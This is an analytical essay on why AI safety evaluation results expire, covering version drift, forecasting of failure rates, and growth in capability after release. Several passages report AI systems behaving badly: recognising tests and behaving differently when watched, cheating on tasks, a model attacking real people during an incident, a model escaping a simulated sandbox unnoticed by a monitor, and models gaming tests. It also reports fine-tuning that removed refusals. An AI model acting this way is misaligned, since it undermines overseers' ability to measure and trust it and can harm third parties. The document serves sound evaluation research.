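A model shows evaluation awareness when it can tell, or reasons, that it is being tested. To measure this, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 generate transcripts in traditional tests and in real use, then had a separate copy of the model classify each transcript as a test or a real conversation. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real ones. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

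A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while working. The model explicitly mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own) and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about the oversight process more generally in 62% of the test transcripts and 0.12% of the real conversations.

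Other developers' models show the same ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that allow people and software to oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

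In 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report. That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was. But written reasoning may also understate awareness, because models can now do more without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best among the tested models.

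### A steady score can hide a change

Suppose a model treats a fraction a of its test runs as tests. Let f₁ be its failure rate in those runs and f₂ its failure rate in the rest. Then

test score = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₂

Suppose neither the old model nor the new one ever fails in test runs it recognises as tests. The old model recognises 20% of runs and fails in 5% of the others, so its measured failure rate is 0.8 × 5% = 4%. The new model recognises 80% and fails in 20% of the others, so its measured failure rate is also 4% (0.2 × 20%). If real conversations rarely look like tests, each model's failure rate in use is close to f₂, its failure rate in the runs it doesn't recognise, which is 5% for the old model and 20% for the new one.

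The test score hasn't changed, but the failure rate in use has risen from about 5% to about 20%. Running the test more often wouldn't reveal this, and CUSUM would find no change in the scores. The structural break is in the relationship between the score and real behaviour, which the developer can't see without separately measuring one of them.

An experiment with two recent Anthropic models suggests how quickly this relationship can change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested both on a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but it reduced Claude Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. A tester whose prompt included the line would therefore have measured a 46-point drop in cheating between the two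 models, twice the 23-point drop measured without it. The experiment used only one artificial environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

For this reason, evaluators already disagree about how to interpret real results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested in work on a July 2026 security incident. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised they were being evaluated, and a lower failure rate alone can't settle that.

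### Awareness can also make a score look worse

Sceptics usually worry that a model will behave too well in tests. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless during testing and act differently after release. The evidence so far is mixed on whether models behave better in tests.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded when they met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six behaved less safely in OpenAI's tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose for the evaluation changed the results substantially, in one direction if the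 purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

A model can also behave dangerously while believing that its setting is simulated. During the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the institute's test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said this would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation.

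These findings weaken the claim that a model's awareness of being tested always hides danger, but they don't make the test score reliable. In the formula, f₁ can be higher or lower than f₂, and the difference can depend on what the model takes the test to be about, so a developer can't apply one standard correction to every result.

### Making tests look like real use

The most direct remedy is to remove the difference between tests and real use. Williams and colleagues built tests by having the new model write the next reply in past user conversations. The detector classified 5.12% of these transcripts as tests, almost the same share as it did for real traffic. By December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed this kind of simulation among the company's methods.

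Those figures come from GPT-5.2 in ordinary chat, so a developer would need to check them again for each new model and for agents that use tools. Tests based on past traffic also can't show what happens in situations that no user has created yet. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a step change in model capabilities. This brings the argument about awareness back to the earlier one about location shifts.

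### Measuring awareness alongside the score

Developers can also track models' awareness of being tested and re-test when it rises. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to find cases where this awareness shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

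cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness changed behaviour, in either direction or size. The formula shows why this matters. The percentages are at best an estimate of a, and interpreting the score also requires f₁ and f₂. Comparing runs with and without a statement that the model is in a test would help to estimate them, but Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that testers should also vary the stated purpose. Outside evaluators often can't do all of this. Apollo Research argues that they need access to models' internals, because some awareness never appears in the written reasoning.

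A wider safety margin can absorb some of the remaining uncertainty. If the model never fails in runs that it recognises as tests, its failure rate in use is the rate measured in testing divided by (1 − a), where a is the share of test runs it recognises. The margin then has to cover a factor of 1.25 when a is 20%, 5 when it is 80%, and 25 when it is 96%. Once a model recognises nearly every test, a small error in the estimate of a changes this factor greatly, and no reasonable margin is wide enough.

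### Safeguards that don't depend on the score

The last reply is to limit the damage a model can do if its test results turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this approach. It argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and, separately, that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the assessment had missed something. It calls prevention "likely" for misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but "somewhat likely" for misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

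Test results for safeguards can expire in the same way. In one AISI experiment, a monitor watched models' actions while they tried to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off got out unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for previously tested models. A company that had tested its monitor only against the earlier models would have overestimated its protection against the new one. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

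Restricting what a model can access gives protection that depends less on how the model behaves. If an agent has no credentials for a payment system, its failure rate on fraud tests matters much less, whether or not it recognised that it was being tested. Engineers can check these restrictions with ordinary security tests, which don't become less reliable as the model gets better at recognising alignment tests. However, a more capable model may still find a flaw in the restrictions, and an agent with fewer permissions can do less useful work.

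## How fast measured behaviour changes in practice

Restricting what a model can access reduces the useful work a company gets from it, so how heavily the company should rely on restrictions depends on how long its test results stay valid. The pace of change also affects whether a log of changes is enough or developers need expiry dates or monitoring as well. Researchers have measured change across several years of new models, from one version to the next, and in models that keep the same name.

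### Fifty published findings, tested again

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings about language models and checked whether they still held. They repeated each paper's set-up on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend line by release date and compared its value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

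e = effect in current models / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is at its original strength, and an e of 0 means it has gone. Queen and Zou call a finding expired when e is 0.2 or less. For example, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. If the effect is that percentage, the finding expires when the fitted rate falls to 11%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 now rarely invent citations, but some recent models still do. Because expiry is judged from the trend, a finding can expire while it still holds for some models.

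| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Yielding to jailbreaks and planted instructions, inventing names of software packages, social biases |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | With the next group, mostly preferences and judgements |
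| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own writing when acting as judges, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Queen and Zou report that within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had stopped holding or become much weaker. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on the study, writes that the effects that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average, and that about 60% of the effects were still visible two years after publication. In the report's examples, models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the behaviour, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

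The 16-month average leaves out every finding that has not yet expired, so it understates how long a typical one lasts. The two-year figure is a better guide. If findings expire at a constant rate, 60% survival after 24 months means that about 2.1% expire each month and half are gone after 33 months. A decision that needs 80% confidence could rely on such a finding for 10 to 11 months, compared with seven months under the made-up rate of 3% a month used earlier for alignment results. However, these findings are about language models in general, and nobody has shown that safety results for a single model expire at the same rate.

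Most of the expired findings describe mistakes that newer models no longer make. This helps users, but the same general progress can also invalidate dangerous-capability evaluations. It can make "models can't plan this attack" false, just as it can make "models can't do arithmetic in an unfamiliar base" false. Relying on an old finding that models do something badly is therefore risky when safety depends on that weakness. Relying on an old finding of harmful behaviour is more likely to err on the safe side, since it usually overstates the problem in current models.

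Behaviour did not always improve, though. Six of the eleven findings on deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) expired. Newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, but their praise follows the user's preference more closely. A developer who tested only the first behaviour might have concluded that sycophancy was disappearing.

The findings Queen and Zou chose probably appear to expire sooner than most. Widely cited papers often describe striking failures, which developers have a reason to fix, and the papers' own examples can end up in training data. For example, a model may have learned how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry" without getting much better at counting letters. Large effects also attract attention, but some look large partly by chance, and those tend to shrink on any re-test.

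Slow publication adds to the problem. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper which reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on long-answer questions, but which tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Faster journals would help only partly. One study in Iacono's sample was published three days after acceptance, and its newest model was already about 287 days old.

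### From one version to the next

Most safety decisions concern a particular line of models, so it matters whether a result for one version also describes the next. In *The Moving Target* (2026), Fan, Li and colleagues tested three successive versions of each of four small open models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, and asked every question in three ways. Scores changed by 8.0 percentage points on average between consecutive versions, which were released at most nine months apart.

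To estimate how much of that movement is due to chance, Fan and colleagues simulated scores as if all three versions in a line had the same true success rate. The simulated scores moved by 2.2 points on average, and the observed movement was 3.6 times as large. They present this comparison as a measure of size, not a significance test, because the simulation treats scores as independent even though every version answered the same questions.

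Newer versions scored lower in 19 of the 40 comparisons. In seven of those, the score fell by more than five points, so a developer who had carried the old score forward with a five-point margin would have been wrong. The model lines also differed greatly. Qwen's truthfulness score went from 42.5% to 51.3% and then to 24.7%, while Mistral's stayed between 50.0% and 51.2%. Across all five tests, Qwen's scores moved by an average of 11.3 points and Mistral's by 3.7, calculated from the published scores. A single expiry period for every developer would be too long for some or needlessly short for others.

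None of these models has more than 12 billion parameters (weights), and some new versions were larger than the ones they replaced. Fan and colleagues also ran the models in compressed form and modified four of the five tests. They conclude only that a developer should measure again after each materially new release. They say their data can't support any fixed number of months between re-tests.

### Forecasting failures before release

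Williams and colleagues studied the same question at OpenAI with large commercial models and real users. They simulated the use of a new model by replaying conversations with the previous model and having the new one write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Eleven were harmful content or harmful treatment of users, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the rest were forms of dishonesty. After release, they used the same grader on a sample of real conversations to see how well the simulations had predicted the new model's behaviour.

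The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after release but before looking at the real failure rates. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released about three months apart, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These are some of the larger changes and larger errors, in cases per 100,000 replies:

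| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

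A developer who reused the GPT-5.2 result for tool honesty would have expected less than a third of the true rate. The simulation's estimate was within 5% of the true rate.

The method was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12. It was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. OpenAI's usual test set, made up of prompts that had caused failures before, was right in only seven of the 13 cases. Across large changes in every kind of behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, the simulation was right 84% of the time. The usual test set has no equivalent figure because it does not cover the dishonest behaviours.

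Predicting the size of a change was harder. The researchers had planned to show that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better than assuming every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level, but they found no evidence for this (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less, a weakness it shares with intercept correction.

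An error in the old data also affected this comparison. The researchers had first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 268, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Correcting the data raised the p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. A developer who measures the current model badly will also misjudge how much the next one has changed.

### The calculator

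The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have revealed the problem in advance. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic during the period, so this is a single success with a fairly common behaviour.

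The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that the users and requests matched real use, but the largest errors remained. With a perfect copy of the real product's software, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. If so, the forecast was wrong from the start because the test did not reproduce the deployment conditions, and a more recent sample of conversations would not have corrected it.

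Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with another model imitating the tools' responses. They then asked a model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only network services, that rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions.

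### Testing whether forecasts have stopped working

A developer that publishes forecasts for each release can also check whether its forecasting method still works. The economists Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a test for this in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (2009). It starts from the "surprise loss":

surprise loss = error after the forecast − average error in the earlier data

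If the method works as well as before, surprise losses average about zero. Giacomini and Rossi divide their average by its standard error and report a breakdown if the result is too large to put down to chance, which in a long series means above about 1.64 at the 5% level. They also offer a correction for the fact that a model nearly always fits the data used to build it a little better than new data. They applied the test to forecasts of US inflation based on its relationship with unemployment and found a breakdown.

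For safety evaluations, "before" would be a developer's record on past releases and "after" would be its newest release. OpenAI's published rates for nine types of disallowed content allow a rough trial. The error is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a forecast missed, so a forecast of half or twice the true rate has an error of 0.69. The average error was 0.36 for GPT-5.1 (a typical miss by a factor of 1.4), 0.75 for GPT-5.2 (a factor of 2.1) and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 (a factor of 1.5).

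The surprise loss for GPT-5.2 is therefore 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.39. Its standard error across the nine categories is about 0.19, so the loss is about 2.1 times its standard error, just above the threshold of 1.86 for so small a sample. The test would have signalled that the accuracy achieved on GPT-5.1 no longer applied. For GPT-5.4, the average error on the two earlier releases was 0.55, so the surprise loss is negative and there is no sign of a breakdown.

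The warning is weaker than it looks because one simulation produced all nine forecasts, so their errors are probably related, and the rarest categories contained very few cases. The test also averages over categories, which is a more serious problem. Calculator hacking is not one of the nine, and the test gives a clean result for GPT-5.4, the release that produced the 21-fold miss. Even in an average over all 20 behaviours, that miss would add only about 0.15. A developer would need to run the test separately for each severe behaviour, using a series of weekly forecasts, because releases alone provide too few observations.

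### Changes while the model stays in place

Williams and colleagues also compared weekly failure rates within each deployment. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more during a single deployment than from one model to the next. A new model made the bigger difference only for the most changeable quarter of behaviours. Taken at face value, this is a serious problem for anyone who waits for a new release before testing again.

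But OpenAI updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during the same weeks, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these edits from the effects of changes in users. A complete change log would include those edits, so part of the variation may be consistent with the view that results hold until something changes.

Chance probably explains part of the variation too. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over just over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week if spread evenly. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about three times a week, and counts that small often double or halve even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. More common behaviours, such as overstating certainty, would appear dozens of times a week, so variation in their counts would be more likely to reflect a real change.

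The age of the test conversations also matters. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of cases, they could still tell from the old conversations which of two models would misbehave more, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

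The gap can't all be due to age. WildChat's users agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access, and their requests may have differed from those of ordinary customers even at the time. The comparison still suggests that old prompts lose value gradually. An outside auditor with nothing better could use them to spot a large rise in a behaviour, but could use them to verify that a rate is below a limit only if the margin is at least two- or threefold.

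### Models that keep their name

The best-known study of how a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same is now mainly of historical interest. As *Version Drift* recounts, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks including mathematics, code and sensitive questions. They found substantial differences and called for continuous monitoring. Each version had its own dated name, but OpenAI moved customers who used the undated name "gpt-4" from the March version to the June version by redirecting that name.

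The most quoted result was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers, from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried other numbers, the March version classified almost all of them as prime and the June version almost none. The default answer had changed, but neither version could do the task. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added numbers that were not prime and reported a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%. They had also found that far less of the June version's code would run as written, but much of this was because the model now put formatting marks around the code.

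A customer whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen it fail in June, whatever the reason, so a claim about the model's behaviour had expired. The test did not show that a claim about its capabilities had expired too. A refusal test could mislead in the same way if an update changed the wording of refusals and an automated grader stopped recognising them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin found in a 2024 survey that some services offering Llama models did not match the weights Meta had released. This doesn't show that those services became less safe, and because the survey covered only one point in time, it can't measure how often services change.

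Daily tests of one model give better evidence on speed. Many users believe that companies quietly weaken models some weeks after release. NinjaHawk (2026) tested this for Claude Opus 5.5 in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*. The project, LiveNerf, began two and a half days after the model's launch in September 2026. NinjaHawk asked the model 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge, four times each. About 97% were useless for detecting small changes because the model's answers were always right or always wrong. The daily test uses 78 of the questions on which its answers varied, with the same software and settings each time.

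The model scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Each difference from the first period has a standard error of 1.8 points, so neither is significant. The test could reliably detect only lasting changes of about 6.6 points or more.

That limit is in one way stricter than it sounds, because NinjaHawk chose questions at the edge of the model's ability, where a small loss of quality should show up most. If only those 78 questions were affected, a 6.6-point fall on them would lower accuracy on the full set by about 0.2 points.

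NinjaHawk's own checks show that the test is weak in other ways. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 lowered measured accuracy by 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3, so accuracy in a short trial could not distinguish the two models. Output length was a clearer signal, as Opus 5 wrote about 23% less text. Setting Opus 5.5 to its lowest reasoning effort reduced its output by 62%, while its accuracy fell by 8.3 points, though that estimate is uncertain. Over the 30 days, the median length of its answers stayed between 588 and 606 tokens (word fragments), which is some evidence against a hidden cut in effort.

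Some of the questions were also flawed. When NinjaHawk reviewed 80 of them, eight seemed to have the wrong official answer and about 30 were ambiguous. Choosing questions that a model answers inconsistently tends to select bad questions along with hard ones. LiveNerf measures accuracy on exam questions, so it doesn't show whether the model's refusals or honesty changed in the same month. The rate of a severe failure could rise from 10 to 30 per 100,000 conversations without affecting any of these scores.

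### How quickly users move to new models

Whether a model's test results would hold for a year matters less if users leave the model within weeks. The dates of OpenAI's conversation samples give an indication of how quickly models are replaced. OpenAI sampled GPT-5 conversations from 7 August to 11 November 2025, GPT-5.1 conversations from 12 November, and GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December. GPT-5.4 followed in March 2026. The sampled model therefore changed after 97 days, then after 29, then after about three months. If a six-month evaluation schedule had started with GPT-5, GPT-5.2 would already have been in use by the first re-test.

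These dates come from the vendor, which chose the sampling periods for its own study. They show when each model was in use, but not what share of users had moved to it. ChatGPT users have little say in which model they use, because OpenAI sets the default. Business customers who build a product on a particular version have reasons to keep it, though the provider may withdraw it, as Facchini found. The title of *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) suggests that researchers, too, are using each model for less and less time.

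The most widely used products switch models often, so the arrival of a new model is the most important trigger for re-evaluating them. Expiry dates matter more for versions that customers have pinned and for open models, which no provider can withdraw.

### Data that would settle the question

None of these studies separates the possible causes of a change in a deployed model. A developer could do so by following one product for a year with four records:

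- weekly answers from a frozen copy of the model to a fixed set of prompts
- weekly answers from the live product to the same prompts
- failure rates in a graded sample of real conversations, with saved answers to check the grader
- a dated log of every change to the model, system prompt, tools and safeguards

If nearly every lasting shift in the failure rate followed a logged change, developers could rely on the log. If the rate often shifted without a logged change while the answers to the fixed prompts stayed the same, only monitoring would catch it. If shifts were about equally frequent in many products, developers could calculate expiry dates from data. The sceptics' case would be strongest if investigators kept finding serious failures while all four records showed nothing unusual.

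The samples would have to be much larger than those in the OpenAI study. A developer would need to grade about 800,000 conversations in each week to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 failures per 100,000 between one week and another, at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly 30 times the weekly sample for GPT-5.2. Only a company with a very popular product has that much traffic, but it could publish the weekly rates and the dates of its changes without releasing any conversations.

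## Whether an unchanged model becomes more dangerous after it is tested

Weekly tests of a frozen model with fixed prompts only show what it does when people use it as they did at release. People can later get more out of the model by writing better instructions and software for it, connecting it to new tools, letting it work longer on each task, or training it further. Any of these changes can disprove a claim that the model "cannot" do something, and the developer's dependency register will have no entry for changes made by outsiders.

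A result expires in this way only if people invent the better method, or become able to afford it, after the test. If testers could have used it at release, the result was wrong from the start.

### Measuring a gain in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare such improvements. Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a general knowledge test may represent very different gains. They therefore asked how much more computation a developer would have needed to train an equally good model without the improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

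compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the model, and C′ is the training computation that a model without the improvement would need to match the improved model's score. In one example, a small version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy picked the most promising one. Together they outscored a version of GPT-3 that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 26. The extra training took about 0.05% as much computation as the original training, but producing each answer took about 200 times as much as before.

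Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions had a gain of more than 3,900 on that skill but none on many other language tests. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people could afford to improve a model than to build one.

These numbers are large compared with the safety margins developers have used. A single improvement with a gain of 6 in a dangerous domain would use up the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy.

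The estimates are rough, because Davidson and colleagues took the scores from other researchers' papers, which tend to feature the tests where a new method does best. A huge estimated gain can also mean that extra training barely helps on that test. One estimate was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of their highest figures implausible. They also suspected that combining several improvements brings diminishing returns. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before release, so a new model's first score already includes some of the gains from 2023.

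### Better instructions and software

Asking a model to reason step by step gave an estimated gain of more than 9 on many tests, although Davidson and colleagues think that figure is too high. Software can add more. One program had GPT-3.5 try several approaches, check the results and learn from its failures. This let GPT-3.5 beat an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, using about 80 times the usual computation per answer.

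OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a similar effect in current hacking tests. During a long task, a model can run out of room for the record of what it has done. Compaction replaces the older parts of that record with a summary so that the model can continue. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks when the software running it included compaction. Adding compaction to a model that was tested without it may therefore make the model more capable of such attacks, even though its weights haven't changed.

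A model can also seem to improve because a later test is marked less strictly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. If testers checked for this in a model's first test but not in a later one, its score could rise even if the model had not improved.

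### New tools

Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching a small model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine produced a gain of more than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions. Other tools let a model do things it can't do with text alone. In 2023, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment. Given a single instruction, the system could research a substance, plan how to make it and write code to run the equipment, abilities that a test of GPT-4 as a chatbot would not have measured.

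How much a tool helps depends on the task. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues studied gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Web browsing accounted for much of the improvement they achieved in biology. In hacking challenges, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

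### More computation per task

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, and a user with more money can set a higher limit. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported hacking tests that AISI and the security company Irregular had run with unusually high limits. AISI wrote that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so many attackers could afford it.

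AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a change in a model's time horizon, the length of hacking task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a limit below 30 million tokens. According to OpenAI's playbook, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million in AISI's network tests improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at 100 million.

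Outside hacking, the effect varies much more. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much higher limits on five other tests:

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
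| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because the usual token limits were already high. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those tests by about 25%. HealthBench is a clearer case of a real plateau, since raising the limit about 600-fold made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

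These experiments compare two token limits rather than two dates. The difference between limits will also appear over time if tokens get cheaper or users get used to spending more. Testers have already raised their usual limit for FrontierMath from 100,000 tokens to 1 million.

Higher limits eventually stop helping old models. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off earlier than those of most newer ones, and AISI found that older models gained less at hacking. A test with a low limit therefore understates a new model's ability more than an old one's.

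### Fine-tuning by others

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while preserving the model's general abilities. They then trained one version on biology and another on hacking challenges.

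The released model scored about 0% on long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The biology version scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. Removing the refusals accounts for part of that rise, since the original score did not measure the model's ability. The biology version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

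Fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Without hints, the model's success rate in five simulated network attacks was 0% both before and after. Its score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Other methods, such as training it on a stronger model's solutions, added at most four points. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks, so the researchers weren't surprised that more hacking practice helped so little.

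A better-equipped attacker might have achieved more. The training sets were small and had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and the surrounding software was simple. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including testing stronger software.

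### From 20% to 50% in six months

Suppose a model solves 20% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation at release. The developer has set an alert level of 50% and will test again in six months. If better use of the model adds g points each quarter, then

score after six months = 20 + 2g

and the score reaches 50% when g is 15. If the gains multiply instead, the score has to grow by about 58% a quarter, from 20% to 32% and then 50%. If testing and adding safeguards take another three months, the score has to stay below 50% for nine months, so the developer can tolerate a gain of only 10 points a quarter.

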